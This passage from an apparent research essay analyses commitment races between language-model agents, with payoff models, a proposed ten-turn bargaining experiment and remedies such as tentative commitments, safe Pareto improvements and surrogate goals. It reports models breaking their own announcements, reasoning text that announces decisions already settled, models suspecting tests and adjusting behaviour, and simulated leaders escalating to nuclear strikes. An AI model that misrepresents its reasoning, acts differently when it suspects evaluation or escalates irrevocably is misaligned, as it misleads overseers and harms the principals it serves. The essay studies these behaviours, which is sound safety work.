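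Similarity between models is a serious problem when a race depends on the order of reasoning, because when two similar models make matching choices, the experimenter can't easily tell whether one predicted the other or both had the same tendencies. Some similarity does little harm when the race depends on clock time, since the experimenter can check the record to see which model committed first.

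Models have also been trained on many descriptions of these games, including Chicken and the tactic of throwing away the steering wheel, so a model that commits early may just be repeating what it has read. *AI Arms and Influence* (2026), which set frontier models against each other in simulated nuclear crises, found explicit reasoning about commitment in 85% of Claude's games, 71% of Gemini's and 62% of GPT-5.2's. At low levels of escalation, Claude's actions matched its signals 84% of the time, but at middle levels it went further than it had signalled 70% of the time. That does not fit Schelling's advice about credibility, so repetition alone does not explain everything the models did.

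Commitment races between human negotiators are real even when the negotiators know Schelling's work, and the same applies to models trained on it. If models commit too early and make incompatible demands, the harm is the same wherever they learned to do it. Familiarity mainly makes it harder to tell whether they discovered the incentive for themselves. Less familiar games would help. *Agent Island* (Murphy, 2026), for example, made agents compete against other adaptive agents, partly so that material from training would be less useful to them.

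A race in the order of reasoning is even harder to stage. Kokotajlo's agents must decide how long to think while they still know little about one another. A model trained on decades of game theory did much of that thinking during training, and an experimenter can't easily return it to the ignorance in which the race is supposed to start.

### Whether the agents believe the lock

An agent may not believe that a choice is final just because its instructions say so. Models often don't let even their own statements limit what they do next. *When Agents Lie*, by Shi and colleagues, includes among its games El Farol, in which players want to visit a bar only if it isn't crowded. Llama agents playing one another broke at least 95% of their announcements in every round. Those announcements were not binding, so the agents had not misunderstood the rules. But a model with this habit might treat "you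 cannot change this later" as an announcement that nobody has to respect.

Disbelief in the other side's commitment would spoil a race of either sort. A driver who doubts that the other's steering wheel is gone has no reason to swerve, and if the two then crashed, an experimenter might mistake the result for a commitment race. However, this objection is about what particular models believe, which an experimenter can test, for instance by letting the models try to break a locked choice in practice rounds.

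### Observing the order of reasoning

Finding out which agent reasoned first is harder. *The belief-action gap in language model agents* (2026) suggests that the text a model writes while it thinks is a poor guide to timing. The study measured which action a model preferred at successive points in its reasoning. In all but one of the 753 decisions where the text explicitly settled on an action, the model's preference had already become stable, typically 523 tokens earlier (a token is a word or part of one). An agent might therefore fix its demand, discuss its opponent, and only then announce the demand as if the discussion had led to it.

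The same method could give experimenters better evidence than the text does. Models changed their preferred action six times on average before settling. The average probability of the action they finally took rose from 0.35 in the first tenth of the reasoning to 0.92 in the last quarter. An experimenter could check whether an agent's demand became stable before or after it began considering the other side. This would not show why the agent settled when it did. It might have stopped thinking about its opponent to protect its bargaining position, as in Kokotajlo's race, or out of haste, because it had found an answer it liked, and both could produce the same measurements.

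## The view that commitment races can be staged now

An experimenter can use ordinary software and today's models to stage a race in clock time, but not a race in the order of reasoning. The experimenter has to give agents a tool that binds them, let them choose when to use it, and include a verification delay.

The Center on Long-Term Risk, a research organisation that tries to prevent conflict between powerful AI systems, gives a simple example. Two AIs want the same resource, and each can lock a successor agent into demanding 60% of it. Each needs time to verify what the other has done, so both may lock in their demands before either sees that the other has done the same. The demands then add up to 120%. The successor could be a short program that asks for 60%, ignores every reply and accepts no edits, and current models can write one.

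Such an experiment would show more than the incentives its designer had put in, because those incentives don't settle the outcome. Even the simplest version of the game has several equilibria, and theory can't predict which of them a particular pair of models will reach, or whether each model will check what the other has done before binding itself.

### A game with 100 points

Suppose two agents divide 100 points. Each can either lock in a demand for *x* points, where *x* is a fixed number above 50, or leave its demand open. Neither learns the other's choice until both have chosen. If *x* is 60, the payoffs are as follows.

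| | Agent 2 leaves its demand open | Agent 2 locks 60 |
|---|---|---|
| Agent 1 leaves its demand open | 50, 50 | 40, 60 |
| Agent 1 locks 60 | 60, 40 | 0, 0 |

This is a form of Chicken, in which locking corresponds to going straight. It has two lopsided equilibria, in each of which one agent locks and the other doesn't, and a symmetric one in which both choose at random. Let *q* be the probability that the other agent locks. Locking then earns (1 − *q*)*x* on average, since it pays only if the other demand is open. Leaving the demand open earns *q*(100 − *x*) + 50(1 − *q*). The two are equal when

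*q* = (*x* − 50) / 50.

At *x* = 60, each agent locks one time in five. Both lock in 0.2 × 0.2 = 4% of games, and each agent expects 0.8 × 60 = 48 points. Larger demands lower this expected score further, because both agents lock more often when the prize is bigger.

| Locked demand | Chance that each agent locks | Games in which both lock | Average points for each |
|---|---|---|---|
| 60 | 20% | 4% | 48 |
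| 70 | 40% | 16% | 42 |
| 80 | 60% | 36% | 32 |
| 90 | 80% | 64% | 18 |

An agent could take 60 or 80 points if it were the only one with the tool, but when both agents have it, each ends up with less than the 50 points it would have had if neither did.

The outcome is even worse if the agents choose *x* for themselves. Any two demands above 50 are incompatible, so a lock on 99 is no more likely to collide than a lock on 60, and it yields more when it succeeds. In the symmetric equilibrium, two agents that care only about points both ask for 99, lock 98% of the time and expect about 2 points each. This extreme prediction assumes that an agent left with 1 point will take it. People often turn down such offers, and some models may too.

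### What the delay changes

The collisions happen because agents see each other's locks only after a delay, and they disappear if each lock is visible immediately. Suppose the scaffolding calls the agents one at a time, in random order, and shows each one whether the other has locked. An agent that sees a lock on 60 gets 40 points if it leaves its own demand open and nothing if it locks, so it leaves its demand open. The agents still race, since whichever is called first will lock immediately and take 60. But no points are lost, and each agent averages 50.

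The delay costs far more when the agents have several chances to lock. Let the game last ten turns, with both agents choosing at once on each turn and learning, before the next, whether the other has locked. On the last turn they face the game already described, which is worth 48 points to each when *x* is 60. On the turn before that, an agent that waits while the other also waits can look forward to only 48 points instead of 50. Waiting has become less attractive, so each agent now locks with probability 12/52, or 23%. In general, if the turns still to come are worth *V* points to each agent, the probability is

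*q* = (*x* − *V*) / (100 − *V*).

Solving the game backward from the last of its ten turns gives each agent about a 33% chance of locking on the first turn, so more than half of all games have a lock on that turn. The agents collide in 19% of games. Each agent's expected score is 40.3 points, hardly more than the 40 it would get by letting the other have its way from the start.

Hiding the locks until the end of the ten turns brings collisions back down to 4%. No agent learns of another's lock in time to respond, so locking on turn one has no advantage over locking on turn ten, and the ten turns amount to a single choice. A shorter delay causes more collisions because an agent that waits may find on the next turn that it is too late.

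These figures are for agents that calculate perfectly and settle on the symmetric equilibrium. Language models may do neither, so the figures are a baseline for comparison, not a forecast.

### A proposed experiment

In this proposed design, two agents built on different models divide 100 points over ten turns, each on behalf of its own principal. On every turn, the scaffolding calls them separately, and each can wait, check whether the other's lock has become visible, or lock a demand of any size. The software keeps locked demands outside both models and rejects any attempt to change them. After the last turn, if both agents have locked, the software awards each its full demand when the demands total 100 or less, and awards both nothing when they total more. If only one has locked, the other receives whatever that demand leaves. If neither has locked, each receives 50.

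| What the experimenter varies | Versions |
|---|---|
| Time until a lock becomes visible | None, one turn, or the whole game |
| Revocability | The lock is final, or it opens if it meets an incompatible lock |
| Thinking time | Free, or one turn for every 500 tokens of reasoning |
| Enforcement | The software rejects changes, or the prompt calls the demand final but the software would accept a change |

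Researchers would mainly measure when each agent locks in its demand, how much it demands, how often the demands are incompatible, and whether each agent checks on the other before locking in.

The version with locks hidden until the end is a useful control because agents gain nothing in it by locking early. Those that rush to lock anyway are acting out of habit. If the same models lock more often and collide more often when the delay is one turn, that is evidence that they are responding to the advantage of being first. With a demand fixed at 60, about 70 games of each version would usually be enough to tell a collision rate of 19% from one of 4%, provided the games were independent.

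A further baseline should test whether an agent gains by locking first. The experimenter places an agent opposite a visible lock on 60 and records whether it accepts 40 points or locks as well, out of defiance or confusion. If the agent also locks one time in six, locking first earns only 60 × 5/6 = 50 points on average, the same as an even split, so agents have no reason to race. Yudkowsky intended his rule for unfair demands to have this effect.

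#### Locks that open

With automatic release, each agent could demand 60 unless it verifies that the other has made an incompatible commitment. The Center on Long-Term Risk doubts that this would be enough to prevent collisions, because an AI may expect its rival to make a high demand if the rival can see that it will back down, and so keep its commitment unconditional.

The payoffs of the 100-point game support this doubt. A lock that opens on conflict earns 60 against an open demand, 40 against a final lock, and 50 against another lock that opens, so it is never worse than leaving the demand open. Suppose both agents adopt it. If one then switches to a final lock, it earns 60 and the other agent earns 40. If both switch, they earn nothing. These payoffs match the original game's, so the equilibrium has the same 4% of collisions. Models might still do better than the equilibrium if a cautious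 model takes the lock that opens and never considers the final one. Other changes to the commitments could serve as further treatments.

#### Charging for thought

Thinking time is awkward to vary because text-only models do not experience the passing of time. *Rational Use of Time for Social Coordination in Humans and AI* (2026) handled this in a card game by prompting such models at simulated time steps. In some versions, a model's partners counted each "wait" it produced as one second. An experimenter could similarly make reasoning use up turns. If every 500 tokens took one turn, an agent that used 2,000 tokens to reason about its position would give the other side four turns in which to lock.

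The experimenter could then test a version of Kokotajlo's claim that a race makes agents commit before they have thought enough. The test would measure whether models cut their reasoning short when it uses up turns, and whether they collide more often as a result. A control in which reasoning uses up turns but nobody can lock would show how much models shorten their reasoning just to save turns.

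#### Refusing to look

In this design, an agent can check on the other side without penalty, and one that checks just before locking avoids colliding with any lock that is already visible. An agent may skip the check out of haste, or because it would rather not see a lock that gives it a reason to yield.

The experimenter could separate these explanations by telling each agent, in half of the games, whether the other has checked. An agent's ignorance may strengthen its position if the other side knows about it, as a blindfold does for a driver in Chicken, but private ignorance only deprives the agent of information. If agents check less often when the other side can see their checks, they are probably using ignorance as a tactic.

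#### Understanding the rules

A collision means little if the agents didn't know how much they would lose from it. Pham, Nguyen-Lam and colleagues (2026), in *Humans Are More Diverse*, simulated a race between AI companies, which choose each round between slow, safe development and faster, unsafe development. Before interpreting any behaviour, they asked the models 41 questions about the rules, the payoffs and the current state of play. Models that recalled the rules well could still be poor at tracking the state or calculating an expected payoff. An experimenter who looked only at their moves might have mistaken these errors for strategy.

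Agents in the 100-point game would have to answer questions such as what each side receives if one locks 60 on turn three and the other locks 60 on turn four, and whether the second agent could have known about the first lock. A practice round would let them try to change a locked demand and see the attempt fail. The experimenter should report results separately for the models that pass. Supplying the arithmetic to models that fail is not neutral, because Pham and colleagues found that verified calculations could change a model's later moves.

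The enforcement treatment tests whether models treat a commitment described as "final" as binding. In one version the software would accept a change, but an agent that believes the prompt has no reason to try making one. Frequent attempts would suggest that the models don't treat a described lock as binding, and would cast doubt on experiments that rely on description alone.

Most pairs should combine models from different developers, with copies of the same model playing each other for comparison. Because models differ in how they interpret announcements, Shi and colleagues advise developers to test particular combinations before using them. A lock leaves less room for interpretation than an announcement, but two models may still disagree about whether to give in to a lock on 60 or retaliate.

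### Agents that strike first

Several published experiments contain some elements of a commitment race. In *Multi-Agent Strategic Games with LLMs*, Maxim Chupilkin had two agents choose in each period whether to attack or do nothing, without seeing each other's choice for that period. The first attack ended the game, so attacking was irrevocable. In the basic version, 52 of 80 games ended in an attack, 51 of them in the first period. Both agents attacked at once in 27 of the 52 games.

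Attacks were more common when agents knew when the game would end. Chupilkin told some agents that it would last exactly ten periods, and all 80 of their games ended in an attack, 60 of them in the first period. The models reasoned backwards from the last period, when nobody would have a reason to hold back. Attacks were less common when agents could send public messages. Only 34 of those 80 games ended in an attack, and both agents attacked in just seven. One GPT-5 agent proposed that each side announce "ATTACK NEXT ROUND" a period in advance, which would have prevented surprise attacks.

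Some current models act irrevocably at the first opportunity when waiting is dangerous, though Anthropic's Sonnet never attacked in the basic version or the one with messages. Chupilkin's payoffs differ from those of a commitment race. His agents did worst by holding back while the other attacked, so attacking was the cautious choice, and GPT-5 defended it as such. In the 100-point game, locking is the gamble, because if both agents lock, each does worse than it would by yielding. The attacks show that some models will hurry to avoid being the victim, but not that they would risk an outcome worse than yielding to get a larger share.

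### Crashes in Chicken

*GT-HarmBench* has the right payoffs for a commitment race. It includes 379 Chicken scenarios on subjects such as military escalation, and across 15 models both sides cooperated in 77% of cases. Most of these models were therefore fairly good at avoiding mutual defection without any commitment.

Mutual crashes rose from 6% to 38% when the prompts described binding contracts, among the six models that received these prompts. Non-binding messages raised them to 26%. Models that learned that the other party would swerve often went straight, which is the best reply to a driver who is certain to swerve. But both drivers had been told that the other would swerve, and nothing held either of them to that promise.

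The agents crashed because each believed the other had given way, whereas in a commitment race each would have bound itself to going straight. The crashes still show that models can respond to a supposed commitment as theory predicts, and crash as a result. They also show why the enforcement has to be real, since the agents could not have crashed if software had made them both swerve.

The scenarios don't include timing, so nobody can commit early or late. The models also acted only as advisers, recommending an action to someone such as a defence minister. An agent that makes the commitment itself might be bolder or more careful.

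### Deadlines and refusal to yield

*AI Arms and Influence*, Kenneth Payne's study of simulated nuclear crises, is closer to a race in pressure and length. GPT-5.2, Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemini 3 Flash played 21 games as the leaders of rival nuclear powers. Each turn, both leaders chose a public signal and an action without seeing the other's choices for that turn. The actions ranged from surrender, through a neutral 0, to 1,000 for all-out nuclear war. The side that escalated further gained territory.

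GPT-5.2 escalated further and won more often in games with a deadline. Without one, it lost all four of its matches against other models, and its typical peak escalation level was 175, which is nuclear posturing. With one, it won six of eight, and its typical peak was 900. Two of the deadline games ended with an all-out strike by GPT-5.2 on the final turn, after its opponent had come to rely on its restraint. Both times GPT-5.2 had chosen a lower level, and a random accident built into the simulation raised it to the maximum. Payne cautions that the deadlines came with particular scenarios, so the stories may account for some of the change. The proposed experiment could avoid this by using the same story with different time limits.

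The models also rarely yielded. In the 268 cases where Payne could see the opponent's response to a nuclear-level action, the opponent de-escalated only 25% of the time. No model ever chose any of the eight available concessions, which ranged from a minor one to complete surrender. Two copies of Claude, which rated each other as highly credible, reached nuclear use on turn four, and their game ended on turn seven.

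If models behaved like this in the 100-point game, they would answer a visible lock with one of their own, and locking first would earn nothing. Collisions would then result from models refusing to yield, not from a race to lock first. There is some reason to expect models to yield more often in this game, because Payne's rules punished restraint with loss of territory, while an agent that yields to a lock on 60 still receives 40 points. Running the baseline with a visible lock would settle whether they do, with little effort.

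Payne's models sometimes reasoned about commitment at length, but they had no way to bind themselves. Their signals were non-binding, and they could reverse course on any turn.

### Demands without locks

Models seem modest when they name their demands at the same time. *Large language models converge on competitive rationality but diverge on cooperation*, by Felipe Affonso, includes a demand game over 100 tokens. Anthropic's models asked for 32% to 41% on average, so two of them playing each other would typically leave 18 to 36 tokens unclaimed. When different models played each other, average demands ranged from 32% to 51%. OpenAI's newest models asked for more than Anthropic's.

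*Tacit Coordination of Large Language Models* (2026) reports a similar result for the Bargaining Table, a game in which two players divide disks on a board without talking. Each player assigns every disk to itself or to the other player, and if they disagree about a disk, both lose 20% of its value. The open-weight model GPT-oss-120B did about as well as a cooperative player when playing against people's recorded choices.

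Neither game gives a player a reason to ask for more, because a large demand cannot influence an opponent who never sees it. A player does have a reason to ask for more when the opponent will eventually see that the demand is locked. If players made modest demands in these games and much larger ones in the 100-point game, that would be good evidence that the opportunity to commit, and not general greed, caused the larger demands.

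| Experiment | Binding action | Choice of when to act | Worst result for an agent |
|---|---|---|---|
| *Multi-Agent Strategic Games with LLMs* | Yes, an attack ends the game | Yes | Holding back while the other attacks |
| *GT-HarmBench*, Chicken | Only in the prompt | No | Both go straight |
| *AI Arms and Influence* | No, signals are non-binding | Yes | Defeat or all-out war |
| Affonso's demand game | No lock that the other side can see | No | Demands exceed the total |
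| *Tacit Coordination of Large Language Models* | No lock that the other side can see | No | Both claim the disks |

No published experiment appears to combine incompatible demands, binding commitments, freedom to choose when to commit, and a controlled delay. Each part is easy to build, so the gap is probably due more to a lack of attention than to any technical obstacle.

### Whether the result would depend on the prompt

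Models can behave differently when the same strategic choice is presented differently. *GT-HarmBench* added explicit numerical payoffs to its Prisoner's Dilemma and Chicken stories. This reduced the share of choices that were best for the group by an average of 10.6 percentage points across 14 models. The drop was between 15 and 30 points for the GPT-5 family and several other models, while Claude 4.5 Sonnet and GPT-4o hardly changed.

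The 100-point game states its numbers explicitly, so it may draw out more aggressive play than a deployed agent would show. The experimenter should therefore also present the same game as a realistic task, for example with two purchasing agents dividing a supplier's limited stock, each able to send an order that nobody can cancel. Collisions that appeared only in the 100-point version would be weak evidence about how agents would behave in commerce.

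A model's choice can depend on how the options are labelled and ordered. *Do Language Models Mix?* (Foster 2026) tested six models on a game in which each player should choose unpredictably. Without written reasoning, one model chose an action 48 percentage points more often when it was labelled Z than when it was labelled W. With reasoning, the models mostly picked whichever option was listed first when the payoffs gave them no reason to prefer either. A model that always does this is completely predictable, but it appears to choose each option half the time if results are averaged over both orders.

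Models' difficulty with randomizing complicates the comparison with equilibrium. When Foster asked models to choose an option with a stated probability, none did so reliably without a random-number tool. A model may therefore lock every time or never, when the equilibrium is to lock 20% of the time. Two models that always lock would always collide, but one that always locks would take 60 points from one that never does, without a collision. A low average collision rate could then depend entirely on which models the experimenter paired.

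Repeated runs of the same prompt may also add little information. Gemma 4, one of the models Foster tested, gave the same answer all 40 times to 65 of 72 versions of a prompt, so a hundred runs of a single prompt might amount to one observation. Experimenters need to use many wordings, labels and orders, and should give the models a source of random numbers in some games.

Foster's results also suggest a sharper test, in which the experimenter gives one agent a 20-point bonus whenever it alone locks 60 and leaves the other agent's payoffs unchanged. In equilibrium, the agent with the bonus should still lock 20% of the time, because its rate has to keep the other agent indifferent between locking and not locking. The other agent should lock 43% of the time, up from 20%. But with reasoning switched on, all six of Foster's models responded strongly to their own prizes where the equilibrium predicts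 no response, as human subjects had done in the same game. The agent with the bonus would therefore probably lock more often. That would still be a race of a kind, but between agents that follow their own incentives and give too little weight to each other's.

### Models that suspect a test

A model may recognize the experiment and behave as it thinks the experimenters want. *GT-HarmBench* used another model to check the reasoning of ten models for signs that they recognized a test and changed their behaviour to pass it. The rate averaged 0.34% and did not exceed 2% for any model. But this check could only catch suspicion that a model wrote down, and a game about dividing 100 points looks far more artificial than the benchmark's stories. Experimenters should therefore assume that models will suspect a test.

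The suspicion matters only if it alters the agents' choices. An experimenter could test this by telling some agents that they are in a study of bargaining and others that they are in a study of safety. If the second group locks less often, the models are adjusting to the supposed purpose, and their restraint elsewhere would deserve less trust. If the groups behave alike, there is less reason to worry, though agents in both groups might still be on their best behaviour. Collisions would be easier to interpret than their absence, because a model trying to look safe has little reason to cause one. Suspicion is therefore more likely to hide a race than to create one, unless the model decides that the experimenters want to see hard bargaining.

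### How long a result would last

The Center on Long-Term Risk plans to test how current models reason about commitments, but acknowledges that it is unclear how well the results will apply to future systems. It also expects clear failures in only a small fraction of high-stakes bargaining prompts. An experimenter would therefore need to test a wide range of situations. Even if the average rate of collisions were low, models might still reliably lock in commitments too soon in a few of them.

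Behavior can also change quickly within a model family. In *Large language models converge on competitive rationality but diverge on cooperation*, Affonso found that cooperation among OpenAI's smaller models fell from 50.3% to 1.5% over successive generations, while Google's rose from 8.3% to 56.8%. Staged races may therefore be most useful as a test that developers repeat on each new model before giving it tools to bind itself or its principal.

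## Whether a race can be defused by changing how commitments are made

In theory, a lock that opens when it meets an incompatible lock does not reduce collisions in the 100-point game, because agents can still gain by choosing one that never opens. More complex designs might work better. If one does, commitment races are an engineering problem, and experimenters can test the solution on current agents. But better commitment devices will not resolve Kokotajlo's worry if each fix only moves the race to another decision.

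### A delay before commitments bind

The boomerang protocol gives each party a fixed period in which it can withdraw any commitment it has made. It is as if a steering wheel thrown out of a car flew back once, giving the driver a last chance to catch it. The parties need a shared registry, such as a blockchain, that records when each commitment was published.

In an example game of Chicken, each driver loses 100 if they crash. If only one swerves, that driver loses 20 and the other gains 10. The drivers will meet in three minutes, and commitments stay tentative for one minute.

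| Time | Event |
|---|---|
| 0:01 | Driver 1 publishes a commitment to go straight |
| 0:02 | Driver 2, who has not yet seen it, publishes the same commitment |
| 0:53 | Driver 2 submits the hash of a final decision: withdraw unless driver 1 withdraws |
| 0:55 | Driver 1 submits the hash of a final decision not to withdraw |
| 1:01 and 1:02 | The tentative periods end |
| 1:04 and 1:07 | Driver 2 and then driver 1 reveal their decisions, and the registry binds driver 1 and releases driver 2 |

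An ordinary device would have bound both drivers by 0:02. Here the tentative period is much longer than the verification delay, so both drivers know who published first before they decide. A driver can make its final decision depend on another driver's only if its own tentative period ends later, so only driver 2 can decide conditionally. If driver 1 stays committed, driver 2 loses only 20 by deciding conditionally, but would lose 100 by insisting on going straight. If driver 1 withdraws, driver 2 gets 10 either way. Driver 2 therefore never does worse by deciding conditionally, and because driver 1 expects this decision, it can safely stay committed.

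Driver 2 could gain by insisting only if driver 1 found out in time to withdraw. The protocol therefore keeps final decisions secret until the tentative period ends. Anyone who learns of a final decision before then can cancel the commitment.

These rules have to prevent new races. The tentative period has a fixed length because, if drivers could end it early, each would hurry to do so. Submitting a hash immediately would suggest that a driver did not intend to withdraw, so the protocol also needs a minimum wait before anyone can submit one. The race to publish first remains. In the 100-point game with demands fixed at 60, this race would waste no points, because the earlier agent would get 60 and the other would get 40. If agents could choose their demands, the earlier one could publish a demand for 99, so speed would matter even more.

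An extra rule lets the parties improve on a hasty result. Driver 2 can propose that both stop, with driver 2 paying 1 and publicly admitting that driver 1 is braver. Driver 2 then loses 1 instead of 20, and driver 1 gets 11 instead of 10. But driver 1 can refuse and wait for a better offer, which brings back ultimatums, and a refusal close to the deadline can lose the deal.

The secrecy rule also has a loophole. Driver 2 could announce a decision publicly and pay a reliable intermediary to hash and submit it. As long as the intermediary never reveals the random string in the hash, nobody can get the commitment cancelled by proving what the decision was. Driver 2 could also use a commitment device outside the registry, so the protocol works only if such devices are harder to use or less credible. And a driver with a reputation for never withdrawing doesn't need to send a message. The protocol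 can therefore remove most of the danger from a race in clock time, but it has little effect on a race in the order of reasoning.

### Why backing down invites higher demands

In *Safe Pareto Improvements Research Agenda*, DiGiovanni describes the worry that a rival will exploit locks that open by demanding more. In the 100-point game, an agent whose lock opens still gets 40 when the rival can demand only 60. If the rival can choose any demand, it can lock in 99 and leave the agent with 1.

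A lock could instead open only some of the time, following Yudkowsky's rule for unfair demands. But if the rival demanded 80 anyway, the lock would stay shut more than a third of the time, and both agents would then get nothing.

### Making a clash cheaper

Another approach is to reduce the loss from a clash without deciding who should yield. If done carelessly, this makes the outcome worse. Suppose the software in the 100-point game gives each agent 40 points, instead of nothing, when both lock 60. If the other agent leaves its demand open, locking then scores 60 and staying open scores 50. If the other agent locks, both choices score 40. Locking therefore never scores lower than staying open. In the symmetric equilibrium both agents always lock, and the average score falls from 48 points to 40.

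The agents would have to bargain as though a clash were still worth 0, even though the principals would in fact receive 40 each. Each principal could instruct its agent to do this. The agents would then lock 20% of the time and clash in 4% of games, as before, and the principals would average 48 + 0.04 × 40 = 49.6 points.

*Safe Pareto Improvements for Delegated Game Playing* (Oesterheld and Conitzer, 2021) calls this kind of change a safe Pareto improvement. A Pareto improvement makes somebody better off and nobody worse off. It is safe if this holds however the parties would have bargained, so they don't have to agree on how likely a clash is or what a fair split would be. In the 100-point game, the change leaves each principal 40 points better off whenever their agents clash and no worse off otherwise, whether they clash in 4% of games or 40%.

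In Oesterheld and Conitzer's example, two countries want the same oil-rich desert, and each lets a commission decide whether to claim it. If both send armies to claim it, they go to war and each gets −3. If only one claims it, that country gets 2 and the other gets 0. If neither does, each gets 1. The countries agree to send their leaders, unarmed, instead of armies. If both leaders claim the desert, no war follows and each country gets 1, but the commissions are rewarded as if the result were −3. Each country must make its instruction conditional on the other giving the same one, since a country that kept its army could invade an unarmed neighbour.

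A safe improvement relies on the agents playing the new game as they would have played the old one, because the payoffs they care about are the same. Language models may not do this. Foster found that relabelling an option can, on its own, change how often a model chooses it. An improvement that is safe in theory could therefore change how often two models clash, and might leave one principal worse off.

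### Surrogate goals

A surrogate goal applies the same idea to threats. According to the Center on Long-Term Risk's *Surrogate goals and safe Pareto improvements*, Caspar Oesterheld proposed it in unpublished work in 2016, and Tobias Baumann named it in a blog post in 2017.

Suppose a rival threatens to spend $100 on negative advertising unless a business leaves the local market. The business's owner gives his agent an extra goal of preventing the rival from burning $100 of its own money, and the agent cares about this exactly as much as about preventing the advertising. The rival can then threaten to burn the money instead. If the agent gives in to 70% of threats, the rival carries out the other 30%, so switching from advertising that would cost the business $500 saves the owner an average of 0.3 × $500 = $150 per threat. The rival gets its way just as often and spends no more than before.

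The rival gains nothing from the switch, so it might still threaten the advertising. DiGiovanni therefore suggests making the agent care slightly more about the surrogate goal than the original one. The rival also has to believe the agent has this goal, so surrogate goals depend on credibility as much as any other commitment.

In *Implementing surrogate goals for safer bargaining in LLM-based agents*, Oesterheld, Riché and colleagues (2026) tested whether language models could respond in this way. They wrote 101 scenarios, each with an ordinary threat, an equally costly threat to burn money, and a pointless threat, such as one to spend the money on pineapple pizzas. In early trials, even strong models often gave in to pointless threats as readily as to ordinary ones, so the researchers added instructions against this.

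Explaining surrogate goals in the prompt worked poorly, but a three-step method did much better. One call to the model checked whether a scenario contained a threat to burn money, a second rewrote that threat as the ordinary one, and a third responded to the rewritten scenario. The third call's input therefore left out the fact that refusing would do no real harm. Fine-tuning (further training on examples) brought GPT-3.5's responses at least as close to the target as the three-step method did.

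A surrogate goal should not affect an agent's other decisions. The researchers tested this with 1,216 scenarios in which money might burn but nobody made a threat. The three-step method changed the models' choices by about 1% to 5%, while fine-tuning changed them by about 9%. The simple prompt changed them by just over 5% when the models reasoned in writing and by more than 10% when they did not.

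The experiment used older models such as GPT-4 and Claude 3 Opus and tested only the target's side. No opponent had to choose between the two threats or decide whether to believe in the surrogate goal. The three-step method also runs in the scaffolding, where the principal could secretly switch it off. A rival that then burned $100 would have wasted its money, so a careful rival would want attested hardware or some other proof that the method is still on.

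### When agents would agree to renegotiate

A renegotiation program first bargains as its principal would have bargained without it. If this leads to a clash and the other side also has a renegotiation program, each program proposes a less damaging outcome, and both accept that outcome if their proposals match. The agents keep their original demands, so offering to renegotiate need not weaken either side's position.

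However, the proposals may not match. DiGiovanni, Clifton and Macé (2024) illustrate this in *Safe Pareto Improvements for Expected Utility Maximizers in Program Games* with an example of two AI assistants scheduling a meeting for their principals.

| Agreed slot | Payoff to principal 1 | Payoff to principal 2 |
|---|---|---|
| Slot 1 | 3 | 1 |
| Slot 2 | 1 | 3 |
| Slot 3 | 1 | 1 |
| No agreement | 0 | 0 |

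If each assistant insists on its principal's favourite slot, there is no meeting. Falling back on slot 3 would help both principals, but each assistant might propose its principal's favourite as the fallback too. The selection problem is that the parties may prefer different improvements, and choosing between them can restart the dispute.

DiGiovanni and colleagues solve part of the problem by letting each program offer a set of acceptable fallbacks. If the sets overlap, a rule that both programs share picks an outcome from the overlap. Each program can include fallbacks that give the other side no more than its worst efficient deal would, without rewarding that side for being stubborn. A deal is efficient if neither side can do better without hurting the other. In the scheduling game, each principal gets at least 1 from any efficient deal, so the programs can guarantee both principals 1.

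In the 100-point game with demands fixed at 60, the same reasoning guarantees each agent 40 points. If agents can demand up to 99, it guarantees only 1 point, barely better than a clash. The guarantee is therefore most valuable when conflict would be far worse than giving in completely, as in a nuclear war.

DiGiovanni and colleagues prove that agents would choose such programs if several conditions hold:

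- Everyone knows the possible outcomes and what they are worth to each party.
- Each program can read the others exactly, including how they would have responded to different programs.
- The parties submit their programs simultaneously.
- Each party is certain that the others won't treat it more harshly for offering to renegotiate.
- When renegotiating makes no difference to its expected payoff, a party chooses to renegotiate.

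A race can easily break the requirement that agents submit their programs simultaneously, because an agent that commits early hopes to influence what the others submit. DiGiovanni reports unpublished work suggesting that the core argument may not need this condition, but hasn't yet checked it precisely. The condition about harsh treatment is also in doubt. As published, the program offers its fallback to any program of the same general type, so an opponent risks little by bargaining more aggressively. DiGiovanni expects that withholding the fallback from such opponents would solve the problem, but hasn't confirmed this either.

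Even a sound fallback may encourage agents to demand more, as the 40-point payment did. DiGiovanni considers two safeguards. The first requires an agent to make the same demand whether or not the other side takes part. The second requires the demand to be the one the agent would have made if it had known in advance that the other side would refuse. An agent that always demands 60%, but would have demanded only 50% if it had expected no fallback, passes the first test but fails the second. It isn't settled which test the other side would insist on.

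### Token games

In a token game, players choose between symbolic moves and commit beforehand to what they will actually do after each combination of moves. In *Expanding and Evaluating the Applicability of Safe Pareto Improvements*, Sauerberg and Oesterheld (2026) add payments between the players. In their version of Chicken, player 2 can also concede, which gives player 1 a payoff of 8 and player 2 nothing. Player 2 would never concede in the ordinary game, because swerving always gives player 2 a higher payoff, but the token game makes use of this option.

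| Tokens | Payoffs in ordinary Chicken | What the players actually do | New payoffs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Both dare | −9, −9 | Crash with probability 5/12, otherwise both swerve | −2, −2 |
| Only player 1 dares | 5, 1 | Player 2 concedes and player 1 pays 3 | 5, 3 |
| Only player 2 dares | 1, 5 | Player 2 concedes and player 1 pays 5 | 3, 5 |
| Both swerve | 3, 3 | Player 2 concedes and player 1 pays 4 | 4, 4 |

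Every new payoff is half the old one plus 2.5, so whichever move was better before is still better. In the symmetric equilibrium each player dares one time in six in both games, but the average payoff rises from about 2.7 to 3.8.

Sauerberg and Oesterheld generated 50,000 random two-player games of each size from three to nine moves per player to find out how often such improvements exist. Token games with payments offered a safe improvement in 46% of the random games, compared with 9% for token games without payments and 6% for Oesterheld and Conitzer's original method. But 71% of the improvements with payments helped only one player. When both could gain, payments tended to make it harder to agree on an improvement, because players could also haggle over how to share the gains.

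Random games may also be a poor guide to bargaining over a fixed sum. The 100-point game has no token-game improvement of this kind, because every outcome except a clash already adds up to 100, so there is no extra gain to share.

Sauerberg and Oesterheld propose selling the losses in such games to an outsider. In the 100-point game, the agents would choose tokens for "lock" and "open", and the software would never destroy points. If both chose "lock", all 100 points would go to an outside investor. An investor who expected this in 4% of games would pay up to 4 points for the right to them. The agents would split the price, raising their average from 48 points to 50. This works only if the agents make no other commitments before the sale and don't learn the price until after they have played.

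*Promises Made, Promises Kept* (2025), their earlier paper on token games, concerns commitments that others can verify afterward. This suits language models, because nobody can tell what a model plans to do by reading its weights. The software for the 100-point game could record the tokens and award points accordingly.

### Trying the remedies with present agents

Most of these remedies need only ordinary software, though some parts would be harder to test.

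| Remedy | What an experimenter could try now | What would be harder to test |
|---|---|---|
| Boomerang protocol | Tentative locks with recorded times and secret final decisions | Whether agents would use it if they had other ways to commit |
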